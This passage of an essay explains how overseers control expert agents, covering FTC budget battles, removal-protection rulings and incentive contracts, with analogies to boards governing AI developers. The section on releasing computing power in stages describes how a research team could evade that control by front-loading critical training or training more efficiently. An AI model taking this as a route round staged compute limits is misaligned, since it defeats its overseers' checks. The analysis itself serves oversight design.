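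Lewis's main example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size. Academics, Congress and the press reviewed the agency and concluded that having so many appointees made it less competent and, in the end, harder to control. Lewis connects these problems with the agency's failure during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The case shows that a president can fill an agency with loyal people and still not get what he wants from it, although one agency in one disaster is not enough to establish how much of the failure the appointees caused.

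The earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With a skilled staff whose aims only half suited it (e = 0.9, α = 0.5), the board could expect 56 out of a possible 100. Suppose it replaces them with loyalists who always choose as the board would (α = 1) but who understand a project only 40% of the time. The board itself still understands one proposal in five, so it can now expect

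0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 0.4 × 100 = 52,

which is slightly worse. The loyalists are an improvement only if they understand more than 45% of the projects, half the old staff's rate. The answer changes if the old staff's favourite projects would do the board positive harm. Their skill then makes matters worse, and an incompetent loyalist is safer than a capable opponent.

Incompetence also weakens the threat of dismissal. Lewis cites an argument by the political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty that politicians struggle to control agencies with little capacity, partly because such agencies are likely to be punished whatever they do. The inequality in its simple form ignores this, since it assumes that an agency which complies is safe. If d₁ is the chance of punishment after defiance and d₀ the chance after compliance, the agency complies when

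(d₁ − d₀) × s > b.

Suppose an agency gains 20 by defying its overseer, loses 100 if punished, and has a 50% chance of being punished if it defies. A capable agency that obeys might still face a 10% chance of punishment for an unrelated mistake. Defiance raises its expected penalty by 40, which is more than the gain of 20, so it obeys. An agency that botches much of what it attempts might face a 40% chance of punishment even when it obeys. Defiance raises its expected penalty by only 10, so it does better by defying.

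Some presidents knowingly accept these drawbacks. In 2004 George W. Bush put Porter Goss in charge of the Central Intelligence Agency. Goss brought in aides from Congress and excluded senior career officials from high-level decisions, and about twenty top career managers left. Senator John McCain, who considered the agency "rogue", wanted Goss to do whatever reform required. Senator Evan Bayh worried about losing so many senior people at a dangerous time. According to Lewis, Republicans in Congress thought gaining control of the agency was worth the departures. Experts who can leave have some power over those who appoint their boss, as OpenAI's board found when employees threatened to quit after it dismissed the chief executive in 2023.

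### Choosing experts without expertise

The quarrel over Goss also shows how hard it is for an overseer to judge competence separately from agreement. Members of Congress who shared the administration's policy views generally thought Goss was repairing the agency, and those who opposed those views thought he was wrecking it. Lewis finds this confusion common among politicians, who tend to see a capable official who pursues the wrong policy as incompetent, and an unqualified one who pursues the right policy as the only competent person in the agency. Lewis quotes the Reagan aide Lyn Nofziger, who said that "anyone who supported Reagan is competent."

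An overseer may lack the knowledge to judge candidates for a technical post. Suppose half the candidates share the board's aims. An interviewer who knows the field can ask what a candidate would do in hard cases and recognize evasive answers. If this interviewer passes 90% of the candidates who share the board's aims and 20% of the others, 82% of those who pass share its aims. An interviewer who doesn't know the field might also pass 90% of the first group, but pass 70% of the others because they have learned what to say. Only 56% of those who pass would then share the board's aims, which is little better than choosing at random. The percentages are invented, but the example illustrates why selection doesn't remove the problem of expertise asymmetry. The overseer no longer has to understand every decision, but it does have to understand the person who will make them, and a mistaken appointment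 affects all the decisions that follow.

A long record is usually more informative than an interview. The Senate Commerce Committee had watched Pertschuk work for years before he went to the FTC. But a record in a junior post doesn't show what someone will do with much more power. The same problem arises when choosing among AI models.

Overseers who know too little to find candidates themselves often ask their expert staff to suggest some. This improves the candidates' competence, since specialists know who in their field is good, but it also lets the staff influence the choice. Suppose policies range from 0 to 10, and the board wants 5 while its staff want 8. If the staff propose three candidates who would pursue 7, 8 and 9, the board will choose the first and get a policy of 7. This is closer to what the staff wanted, even though the board has formal authority over the appointment and chose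 freely among the candidates. The board can avoid this by finding candidates elsewhere, but then it has to assess them without the staff's help.

Political overseers also make appointments for reasons that have nothing to do with control. Lewis describes how the White House personnel operation looks for suitable people to fill important posts, but also for suitable posts to give campaign workers and party supporters. Between 2000 and 2004, as Bush succeeded Bill Clinton, the proportion of managers who were appointees rose by 6 percentage points in liberal agencies, 1 point in moderate ones and 2 points in conservative ones. The large rise in liberal agencies is what one would expect from a conservative president seeking control. The rise in conservative agencies fits patronage better, because Republican job-seekers had the right background for those agencies and wanted to work there. Lewis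 warns that the number of agencies is small and the differences are not statistically significant. Still, an outsider who measures control by counting appointees will include many people appointed for other reasons.

### When several overseers must agree

Most agents answer to more than one overseer. In *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996), the political scientists Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott modelled this by giving the president, the two chambers of Congress and their committees each a preferred policy. An agency can keep any policy that its overseers cannot agree to change. Its freedom depends on how far apart the overseers' preferred policies are and on whose consent a change requires.

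An example shows how much the rule matters. Three overseers want policies 2, 5 and 9 on a line, and each prefers policies closer to its own. They can replace the agent with anyone, and they know what policy each candidate would pursue.

If a majority of overseers can remove the agent, only policy 5 is stable. An agent at 8 loses the job because the overseers at 2 and 5 would both prefer a successor at 5. An agent at 3 also loses it because the overseers at 5 and 9 would both prefer a successor at 5. An agent at 5 keeps the job because a move in either direction would displease two of the three overseers.

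A unanimity rule for removal protects the agent, although the same rule for approving its actions would restrain it. If all three overseers must agree to remove the agent, it can safely hold any position from 2 to 9. At 8, for instance, two of the three would like to replace it, but the overseer at 9 will reject any successor who would pursue a lower policy, and the overseer at 2 will reject any who would pursue a higher one. If the agent moved to 11, it would risk removal, because all three would gain by replacing it with someone at 9.

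The safe range runs between the two overseers who disagree most. If the overseers wanted 4, 5 and 6 instead, unanimity would give the agent only the range from 4 to 6. Adding an overseer at 12 to the original three would extend the range to 12, but adding one at 7 would not change it.

These results assume that the overseers know how a successor would behave. If they don't, majority rule also protects the agent. Suppose the only available candidate is equally likely to pursue 3 or 7, and each overseer wants to minimise the expected distance from its own preferred policy. The candidate will be 2 away from the overseer at 5 in either case, so that overseer will keep any agent who is less than 2 away. In this example, one of the others will always side with it, so the agent can choose any policy between 3 and 7 without losing a majority. Overseers will tolerate more from their current agent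 when they know less about the candidates.

Shared control can fail even when the overseers want the same thing. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two legislative overseers of an agency that carries out a project. Both see what the project costs, but neither knows how much of the cost the agency could have avoided. Either can pay for an audit, which may reveal the truth, and both see the result. Suppose an audit costs 40 and has a 60% chance of success, and the truth would be worth 50 to each overseer. One audit is then worth 30 to each of them, or 60 to both, which is more than it costs. But neither will pay 40 for a benefit of 30, so nobody audits the agency. (The figures are invented.)

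In Gailmard's model, a more effective audit can make overseers more likely to leave the work to each other, because each gains more from doing so. Publicity makes this less likely, since a legislator who exposes waste gets credit that colleagues don't share. Clinton, Lewis and Selin found that Congress had less influence over agencies overseen by more committees. This fits Gailmard's model, but it would also fit Hammond and Knott's, in which the committees disagree, and the survey data don't show which explanation is right.

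### Who can now dismiss a US commissioner

For 90 years, the law protected the leaders of many American commissions from dismissal over policy. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in Humphrey's Executor (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The commission had been evenly divided between the parties, and the dismissals left only Republicans before the Senate had voted on any replacement.

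In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for the president on 29 June, by six votes to three. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, holding that the FTC exercises executive power, that the Constitution gives this power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will too.

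So the president can now remove commissioners, which in the example above means that one overseer can act alone. A commissioner who wants to keep the job has to stay close to the president's position, no matter how many members of Congress prefer a different one. The majority saw this as an advantage because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge.

The opinion also bears on congressional dominance. The majority argued that commissions had never been independent of politics, and that protecting them from the president tended to make them more subservient to Congress. It quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. Weingast and Moran would have agreed with that article. But the opinion offers no new evidence about how agencies behaved, and Feinstein's comparison of committee attention suggested that independent agencies were more independent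 of Congress as well. If the majority is right about the past, its ruling should make commissions less responsive to their committees, because an official who defies the president to please a committee now risks dismissal.

Congress keeps most of its influence over selection because the Senate must still confirm commissioners. But refusing to confirm is a weaker power than it was, since rejecting a nominee leaves the seat empty and doesn't bring back the dismissed commissioner. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could require a quorum, so that a commission with too many empty seats could not act. Congress could also require a supermajority for important decisions, which would give the minority party's commissioners a veto. If the president can dismiss those commissioners, the rule would have to require a fixed number of votes, not a share of the remaining members.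 Both rules would prevent a president from using a commission freely, but they might also prevent the commission from doing its work.

Congress can also take powers away from a commission, divide them among other agencies or abolish the commission. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, observed that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced a commission's powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact one. Lawmakers gave the commissions wide powers on the understanding that presidents could not fully control them, and may find it very hard to take those powers back.

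The ruling's scope is uncertain. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly remove officials appointed by agency heads, or whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad. Metzger thinks it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

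### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court refused to give the president that power over the central bank. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered terms of fourteen years, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave her in office while the litigation continues.

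The majority held that the protection is constitutional and that Trump had not followed the procedure it requires. Before removing a governor, a president has to explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline. Courts can then review whether the cause is sufficient. The majority did not fully define "cause" but said that the threshold is substantial and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

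The argument for a high threshold is that if any past or present misstep were grounds for removing a governor, a president could always find a pretext. Governors would know this, and it would affect what they said and how they voted. A president could then influence interest rates without dismissing anybody, just as Weingast and Moran thought a committee could steer an agency without holding a hearing.

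The Court used history to explain why a central bank should be free from this pressure but the FTC should not. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the fighting that its currency became almost worthless. It responded by giving the task of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First and Second Banks of the United States later had similar independence. The president could appoint and remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton thought that such a bank needed private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". The majority placed the Federal Reserve in this tradition.

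Hamilton's argument gives an overseer a good reason to deliberately give up the power to dismiss an agent. A government that needs money today may want a policy it will regret in five years, and an agent it can dismiss at once has to comply. An agent with a long, secure term can refuse. The overseer then depends almost entirely on having selected the right person, and has to live with a bad choice for up to fourteen years.

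But the argument also applies outside monetary policy. Governments face similar temptations over product safety and competition policy, where the benefits of leniency also come first and the harms later. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. History may be enough to distinguish the two agencies in constitutional law, but it is less help to someone designing a new institution, who has to decide whether the overseer's future wishes or the agent's future conduct is the greater danger.

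The protection also has limits. The Court left open whether Trump has sufficient cause to remove Cook. By 7 August he was trying again, and the White House had demanded a response from her, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). Congress could also repeal the protection. Andrew Jackson, who could not control the Second Bank, ended it by vetoing the renewal of its charter in 1832. For now, Congress has given up control of the Federal Reserve's budget as well as easy removal.

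## Budgets and the threat to withhold them

Unlike the Federal Reserve, most US agencies must ask Congress for money every year. This gives Congress an advantage that it lacks when it tries to change the law. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) explains that presidential vetoes and supermajority rules make an agency's decisions hard to overturn by legislation. But an agency that depends on annual funding gets nothing unless Congress acts, so a single chamber can hold up the money.

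But Congress also has to decide how much money an agency needs, and often only the agency knows what its work costs.

### Who sets the terms

In the economist William Niskanen's model, set out in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), officials want the largest budget they can get. The legislature reveals the most it would pay for each amount of service, and the agency picks the amount that brings the largest budget, provided that the budget covers the cost.

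Suppose Q units of service are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 20Q + Q² to produce. (The equations have Niskanen's form, but the numbers are invented.) The legislature would do best with 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800. The agency instead supplies 40 units for 2,400, which equals both their production cost and their value to the legislature, so the legislature gains nothing.

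Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, replied that no sensible legislature would bargain like this. Congressional committees make the final decision on budgets, and they can decide how the agency must present its costs and who has to go first. Miller and Moe modelled a committee that knows nothing about costs and pays a flat price per unit.

If the committee first reveals how much it would buy at each price, the agency names the price that brings in the most money. In the example, that price is 50, and the committee buys 25 units. The agency has some money left over to waste, but the committee still gains from the purchase.

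The committee does better if it conceals its demand and makes the agency say how much it would supply at each price. An agency that wants the largest possible budget will promise as much as it can deliver at each price, which reveals its true costs. The committee can then buy exactly 20 units.

| Arrangement | Units | Budget | True cost | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's model | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
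| Committee reveals its demand | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 625 |
| Committee conceals its demand | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

So an overseer with no knowledge of costs can, in principle, get the best possible deal, depending on what the agency wants. *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, on adambrown.info, explains that Niskanen later revised the theory so that officials care about the *discretionary* budget, the difference between what they receive and what the work costs. Such an agency would behave like Miller and Moe's profit-seeking contractor and ask for more than its costs even when it has to go first. In the example, the committee would buy only about 13 units, pay 622 for work that costs 444, and gain 533.

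Concealment can also fail if a committee member who wants more of the service tells the agency what the committee would pay. The flat price doesn't require secrecy, but the committee must be able to count the units it buys. Miller and Moe mention the Harrier, a military aircraft that cost $4.6 million each. Nobody can count units of AI research this way, so a board that pays for 20 may not notice if it receives 13.

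### Totals, earmarks, bans and stopgaps

The simplest way to use a budget for control is to raise or lower the total. *Constraining the Federal Trade Commission* (Clarkson and Muris, 1980) calls this a very crude method. The FTC had hundreds of activities, and a lower total would not have stopped any particular one. Congress hardly tried to cut the total. The FTC's appropriation rose from $21 million in fiscal 1970 to nearly $68 million in fiscal 1980, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. Even in 1980, when the agency was under fierce attack, Congress gave it only 1.8% less than it had requested.

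An *earmark* reserves money for a particular purpose. Congress earmarked funds for Truth-in-Lending enforcement in fiscal 1969 and 1970, which may explain some of the early growth in cases that Weingast and Moran attribute to subtler incentives. In 1975 it used an earmark to make the FTC continue investigating the condominium industry, but the earmark was less than 0.2% of the agency's budget. To earmark everything, Congress would have to understand hundreds of activities and keep its knowledge up to date, which Clarkson and Muris observe would turn it into an administrative agency.

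Without earmarks, the agency can move money between activities. In 1974 the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, knew of no law that required the FTC to get a committee's approval first. An appropriations committee tried to restrict the practice for fiscal 1975, but the FTC continued it.

A *spending ban* forbids the agency to use any of its money for a named activity. It requires much less of the overseer, which needs to identify only the activity it wants to stop. The agency can't get around the ban by moving money, because the ban covers all of its funds.

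*Temporary funding* lasts for weeks or months, so the agency soon has to ask for more. This gives the overseer frequent chances to impose conditions, but it also makes long projects hard to plan, including those the overseer wants.

### The FTC runs out of money

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell them something. Westen, who ran the proceeding, describes the plan in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. Broadcasters, sugar producers and many other businesses asked Congress to intervene. The FTC was vulnerable because Congress had gone three years without passing a law specifically authorising its funding, and the agency had relied on temporary measures. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the authorisation bill the agency's "Achilles' heel".

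By the spring of 1980 the FTC, which had 1,600 employees, was running out of money. Some lawmakers would approve more only if the agency lost much of its power to make rules and investigate companies, according to Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019). President Carter refused to sign any bill that would undermine the agency. He asked the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, whether employees could keep working without an appropriation, and Civiletti answered that they generally could not. The FTC became the first agency to shut down under this opinion, which still governs shutdowns, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government forever* (2025).

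On 1 May the House voted 284 to 96 for stopgap funding for the FTC. According to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 863*, the measure took $7.6 million from money meant for international organisations, but let the FTC commit only $5.8 million of it, and only until 31 May.

Carter signed a longer settlement, the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, on 28 May. It barred the FTC from basing its children's advertising rule on unfairness, and from spending its authorised funds for fiscal 1980 to 1982 on starting new rules against unfair advertising. Yet most of the agency's programmes survived, and the act authorised $70 million, $75 million and $80 million for the three years, amounts that Clarkson and Muris found surprisingly generous.

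Congress used the threat of withholding money to obtain restrictions on the FTC's powers. Anyone looking only at the size of the agency's budget would have thought Congress was pleased with it.

The threat also had some effect before Congress acted. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), Chairman Pertschuk recalls that the commission backed down in some matters when legislation was imminent. He writes that he had forgotten that "the Congress held the whip". He may exaggerate the power of the business lobby, but an agency head has little reason to falsely claim that his agency backed down.

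Clarkson and Muris doubt that Congress can often constrain the FTC. They argue that for most of the 1970s, hostile hearings and questionnaires used up the agency's time but rarely changed its decisions. For example, members who wanted more Robinson-Patman cases questioned a prospective chairman at length in 1976, but enforcement remained minimal. They think Congress can constrain the agency only when hostility to it is so widespread that both chambers and the president will accept new legislation, and that such periods are usually short.

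### Budget cuts as signals

A budget cut can influence an agency by reducing what it can afford or by signaling that politicians are displeased. *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (Carpenter 1996) used a statistical model to distinguish these effects and found that budgets worked mainly as signals. This would help explain how a small cut could matter. A 2% cut hardly reduces what an agency can do, but its leaders may change course if they expect a worse cut next year.

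Carpenter also found that hierarchy slows the response, which limits how useful budgets are for control. An example much simpler than Carpenter's model shows why. Suppose what Congress wants changes lastingly, and each level of an agency moves halfway towards the level above it every year. An agency with one level completes half the change in the first year. With three levels, the bottom one completes only an eighth in the first year and takes three years to get halfway. By then the committee may have new members who want something else.

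Executive-branch agencies responded more to budget signals after 1970, which Carpenter attributes to reforms in how the executive branch supervised them. The delay can therefore change. But agencies have to interpret budget signals, which can be ambiguous. If every agency loses 5% in a general round of savings, none learns much about what to do differently.

If money mattered mostly as a signal, the results of an agency's work might not follow its total funding closely. Ruhl, Nash and Salzman (2017), in *The Production Function of the Regulatory State*, found no statistically significant relationship between air pollution and the funding of federal or state environmental agencies. They warn that poor data limit this result. It also supports Carpenter only weakly, since pollution depends on much besides regulation.

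### When withholding money fails

A threat to cut off money has to be credible, but carrying it out usually hurts the overseer too. Suppose an agency's work is worth 100 a year to Congress, and one disputed rule would do 10 of harm. Shutting the agency for a year to stop the rule would lose Congress 100 to prevent a loss of 10. Even if a shutdown were certain to make the agency give in, it would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about five weeks, so an agency that knows this may wait instead of yielding.

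The FTC closed again on 1 October 2025, when funding lapsed across the federal government, and the shutdown had not ended by 7 November. The dispute was not about the FTC this time, but WSGR Data Advisor's *What's Happening at the FTC During the Government Shutdown* (2025) reports that the closure significantly affected its consumer-protection work. That work included children's online privacy and safety, a priority of the agency's chairman. The threat of a spending ban is more credible than the threat of a shutdown because a ban leaves such work alone. A board's threat to defund its company's main AI project is more like the threat of a shutdown, since carrying it out would also give competitors time to catch up.

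The threat also depends on the agent having no other income. In 1980 the FTC could not replace the money that Congress withheld, but a leading AI developer earns billions of dollars a year from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models. If customers cover 80% of a project's cost, an outside funder who withdraws the other 20% can slow the project but probably can't end it.

This weakens investors and governments more than it weakens the company's board. The revenue belongs to the company, and the board can still decide how much of it the research staff may spend. But the staff's work brings in the revenue, so the board may be reluctant to refuse them.

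Finally, cutting an agent's budget doesn't undo what the agent has already built. If the FTC completes a rule and then loses its funding, the rule stays in force until somebody repeals it. Similarly, training an AI model may take months and an enormous amount of computing, but it produces files that people can copy. Suppose training costs 90 and running the finished model for a year costs 10. Before training, a board can stop the project by withholding most of the 100. Afterwards, anyone with the files and 10 to spend can run the model for a year.

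### Jack, the banker and the goose

*The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) uses a fable to show when the threat to end a project can keep an agent honest. Jack can get a particular goose to lay golden eggs, and each week there is a 50% chance of an egg. He can also secretly turn an egg into invisible strawberries and eat them. He has no money and no morals, and he asks a banker to buy the goose in return for half the proceeds. The banker refuses because Jack would eat every egg and report that there had been none.

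Jack then offers a better contract. The banker holds the goose as collateral and opens an account for Jack with some money in it. Jack owes a fixed weekly payment. When he reports an egg, he makes the payment from the proceeds and puts the rest in the account. When he reports no egg, the payment comes out of the account. If there isn't enough, Jack hands over whatever is left and the banker draws a straw. If the straw is long, the banker kills the goose; otherwise he refills the account and they carry on. If Jack ever refuses a payment he could make, the banker takes the account and kills the goose. Jack is free once the account is large enough to pay off the whole debt.

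The banker never learns whether the goose laid an egg, but every egg Jack steals leaves less in the account and brings the goose closer to death. Suppose the goose's future eggs are worth 2,000, of which Jack would keep 1,000 after paying the banker. If stealing an egg worth 100 raises the chance of losing the goose by 15 percentage points, Jack would gain 100 now but lose an expected 150 later, so he doesn't steal it.

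The contract is wasteful because an honest Jack can be unlucky. If the account starts with enough for two payments, the first three weeks have a one-in-eight chance of bringing no eggs, which leaves the account short. With equal numbers of long and short straws, the banker kills a good goose in half of those cases.

It is also hard to enforce. If the contract works, Jack never steals, so when the account runs out the banker knows that Jack has only been unlucky, and both would gain by starting again. But if Jack expects a fresh start, he has no reason to be honest. A board has the same difficulty when a project misses its targets and the staff seem to have done their best.

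Above all, the goose must be an asset that Jack can't drain. If he could make it lay 1,500 worth of eggs this week and none ever again, he would eat them all and let the banker have the worthless goose, since 1,500 is more than the 1,000 he would get by being honest. In the inequality d × s > b, losing the goose is the penalty s, and Jack has reduced it to zero before the banker can impose it. Noe and Young think this makes such contracts hopeless for controlling financial managers, whose job is to change when and how assets pay out.

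### Releasing computing power in stages

Computing power is in some ways a better means of control than money. A research team with a year's cash can spend it early, move it to another project or sign contracts that are expensive to cancel. If a board releases computing time month by month, the team can't use next month's time today, as long as someone outside the team controls access to the machines. The board can also measure how much computing a project has used without understanding the research.

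But the team can still extract the project's remaining value. Suppose an AI project needs 100 units of computing, which the board releases in five stages of 20, and the model becomes dangerous once the team has used 60. The threat to withhold the rest is useful during the first two stages. After the third, the dangerous model exists, and the team no longer needs more computing to cause harm. A team that wanted to escape control would do the most important training first.

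Better methods can have the same effect without any bad intent. If, after the first stage, the team finds a way to train twice as efficiently, the next 20 units do the work of 40. The project then reaches the dangerous level after two stages instead of three, while the board's records show only 40 units used. The board therefore has to make each stage small enough that the project can't cross the dangerous level before the next review. To do that, it needs an estimate of that level, and the people best able to give one are usually on the team.

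The board also has to make sure that the team can't get computing elsewhere. An AI company has many machines that serve its customers, and staff who can divert some of those machines to training don't have to wait for the board to release more computing. Even if the board closes off every other supply, it still has to decide at each stage whether the work has gone well enough to continue.

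## Judging experts by their results

An overseer who can't follow an expert's work can still look at its results. The owner of a football club may know nothing about coaching but can read the league table. Luck also affects results, so the owner has to work out how much to infer about the coach from a bad season.

### What a result reveals

The economist Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on contracts, gave the standard answer in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). He showed that information is worth using in an agent's contract if, and only if, it reveals something about the agent's conduct that the overseer could not learn from the information already in use. The information does not have to be accurate, so even casual supervision can leave both sides better off.

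How much a board can learn from a result depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that result under good conduct divided by its probability under bad conduct. Suppose careful teams deliver a working product 60% of the time and careless teams 30% of the time. A board that initially thinks its team is equally likely to be careful or careless should be 67% confident that the team is careful after a success, and 36% after a failure. If careless teams succeed 55% of the time, a success raises the board's confidence only to 52%. The board can make this judgment without understanding the product, but it needs to know roughly how often each kind of team succeeds, and it may have to ask experts for that.

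In Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the Nobel lecture, the best payment s(x) for a result x satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here f_H(x) is the probability of the result if the agent works hard, and f_L(x) is its probability if the agent doesn't. u′ is how much the agent values a little more money. It falls as pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. λ sets the basic level of pay, and μ is larger when good conduct is harder to induce. If a result is equally likely either way, the bracket is zero and the agent gets basic pay. The agent gets a bonus for results that hard work makes more likely and a penalty for results that it makes less likely.

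Higher earnings can be a sign of less careful work. Suppose a careful team earns 40 in bad times and 100 in good times, while a careless team earns 30 and 90. A team that earns 90 has then been careless and a team that earns 40 has been careful, but an overseer who simply rewards higher earnings will pay the careless team more.

The size of a loss may also be no guide to how careful someone was. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, if good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes, customers should pay a fixed amount towards any loss, however large. Similarly, a board should not punish managers more severely for larger losses if the managers could influence only the chance of a loss.

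Overseers can judge an expert better if they know what caused a failure. Holmström's 1979 article gives the example of a repairman who looks after some of a machine's parts but has no control over another. He should be paid more if that part fails than if one of his own does. Finding the cause costs money, and Holmström suggests that an overseer can save some of it by investigating only after bad results. This is common practice, but then nobody examines a reckless decision that happened to turn out well.

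### Four kinds of agency

Weingast and Moran had tried to answer the political scientist James Q. Wilson's complaint that overseers were inattentive. Wilson's later book *Bureaucracy* (Wilson, 1989) classifies agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do all day and whether they can see what difference it makes.

| Kind of agency | Visible work? | Visible results? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
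| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection, retirement benefits |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols, schools, diplomacy |

Managers at a tax office can count the returns their staff process and the money they bring in. In peacetime, a general can watch every drill without learning whether the troops would win a war. During a war, the general can't watch each unit but soon learns which side holds the ground. A police chief can't follow the officers on patrol or tell how many crimes they prevented.

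Outcome evaluation is most useful in craft agencies, because overseers can see the results there but not the work. In procedural agencies, overseers usually check whether the staff followed the rules. In coping agencies, they rely heavily on complaints. Wilson observed that police administrators rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up, but easily lose them if somebody shows that their officers beat a prisoner. Similarly, a school administrator can survive falling reading scores more easily than a row over a controversial textbook. These officials are penalised mostly for causing offence, so the safest way to keep the job is to avoid complaints.

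Some of an organisation's work can be easier to judge than the rest. The directors of an AI company can see its revenue and how its models score on tests. They will find it much harder to see whether the staff have thought hard enough about what the next model might do.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

When overseers can see only part of an expert's job, judging that part can damage the rest. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom modelled an agent who divides attention between several tasks.

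With a single task, the best share of each extra unit of output to give the agent is

α = 1/(1 + r × σ² × c″),

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck or error in the measure, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If r and c″ are both 1, the agent should get half when σ² is 1 but only a tenth when it is 9. A poor measure therefore calls for a weak reward.

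When an expert has two tasks, the bonus an overseer should pay for one depends partly on whether the other can be measured. A programmer who can spend an hour writing code or testing it, and finds both equally tiring, has no reason to test if the employer pays a bonus only for code. Paying for testing as well would help, but if nobody can measure testing and the product is worthless without it, the best bonus for code is zero. Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why many employees get a fixed wage even when part of their output is easy to count.

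A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The model assumes this, but evidence from Brehm and Gates suggests it is true of most public employees. An overseer who does not reward results therefore depends more on hiring the right people.

Holmström's lecture gives several examples of measured work crowding out other work. Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers' sales every day. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without telling the customers. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, officials used a 2009 test to judge schools. Investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Holmström thinks pressure for measurable success in exploration probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the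 Gulf of Mexico, because small delays in repairing backup systems seemed to carry little risk.

People often supply the figures by which they are judged. In his first job, Holmström collected data from the factories of Ahlstrom, a Finnish company, for a model to help headquarters allocate investment. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded.

An overseer can protect the hidden part of a job by reducing the reward for the visible part. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that the overseer can pay the first worker by results and the second a fixed wage. An AI company could separate sales from safety testing in this way. Training a model is harder to divide, because the same choices may affect both how capable the model is and how safely it behaves.

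### Keeping or dismissing an official

The threat of dismissal is a cruder incentive than a bonus because the agent either keeps the job or loses it. In Maskin and Tirole's model of voters and officials, the effect of this threat depends on what the overseer learns. Maskin (2010) presents the same model in a lecture, *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*

In each of two periods, an official chooses between a popular action, which is right with probability p, and an unpopular one. The official knows which is right. With probability π, which is at least one half, the official shares the public's aims, and otherwise wants the wrong action. After the first decision, the public learns with probability q, the *feedback probability*, whether it was right. The public then keeps the official or picks a new one, who shares its aims with the same probability π. Whoever holds office in the second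 period faces no further vote and so chooses the action they prefer.

Getting the preferred action is worth G to the official, and simply holding office for another period is worth R. The official values the next period at a fraction β of the present one. The value of staying in office, relative to getting one's way now, is therefore

δ = β(G + R)/G.

If β = 0.9, G = 1 and R = 2, then δ = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. This official would give up a preferred action today to be sure of keeping the job.

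### If the public learns nothing

Suppose first that q = 0, so the public has to judge the official by the decision alone. If δ is above 1, every official *panders*, taking the popular action regardless of what they know or want. The public then gets the decision it would have made itself, even though it delegated the decision to someone better informed. It also learns nothing about the official's aims, because both kinds of official behave alike.

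If δ is below 1, officials do what they want despite the threat of dismissal, so their decisions now reveal something about their aims. Suppose p = 0.6 and π = 0.7. An official who takes the popular action shares the public's aims with probability 0.78, compared with 0.61 for one who takes the unpopular action. A replacement would share them with probability 0.7, so the public keeps the first official and dismisses the second. This is sensible on average, but 61% of the officials it dismisses had the right aims and made the right decision.

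The table gives the chance of a right decision in each period for these values of p and π. The last row previews the case where feedback is good enough to discipline everyone.

| Who decides | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
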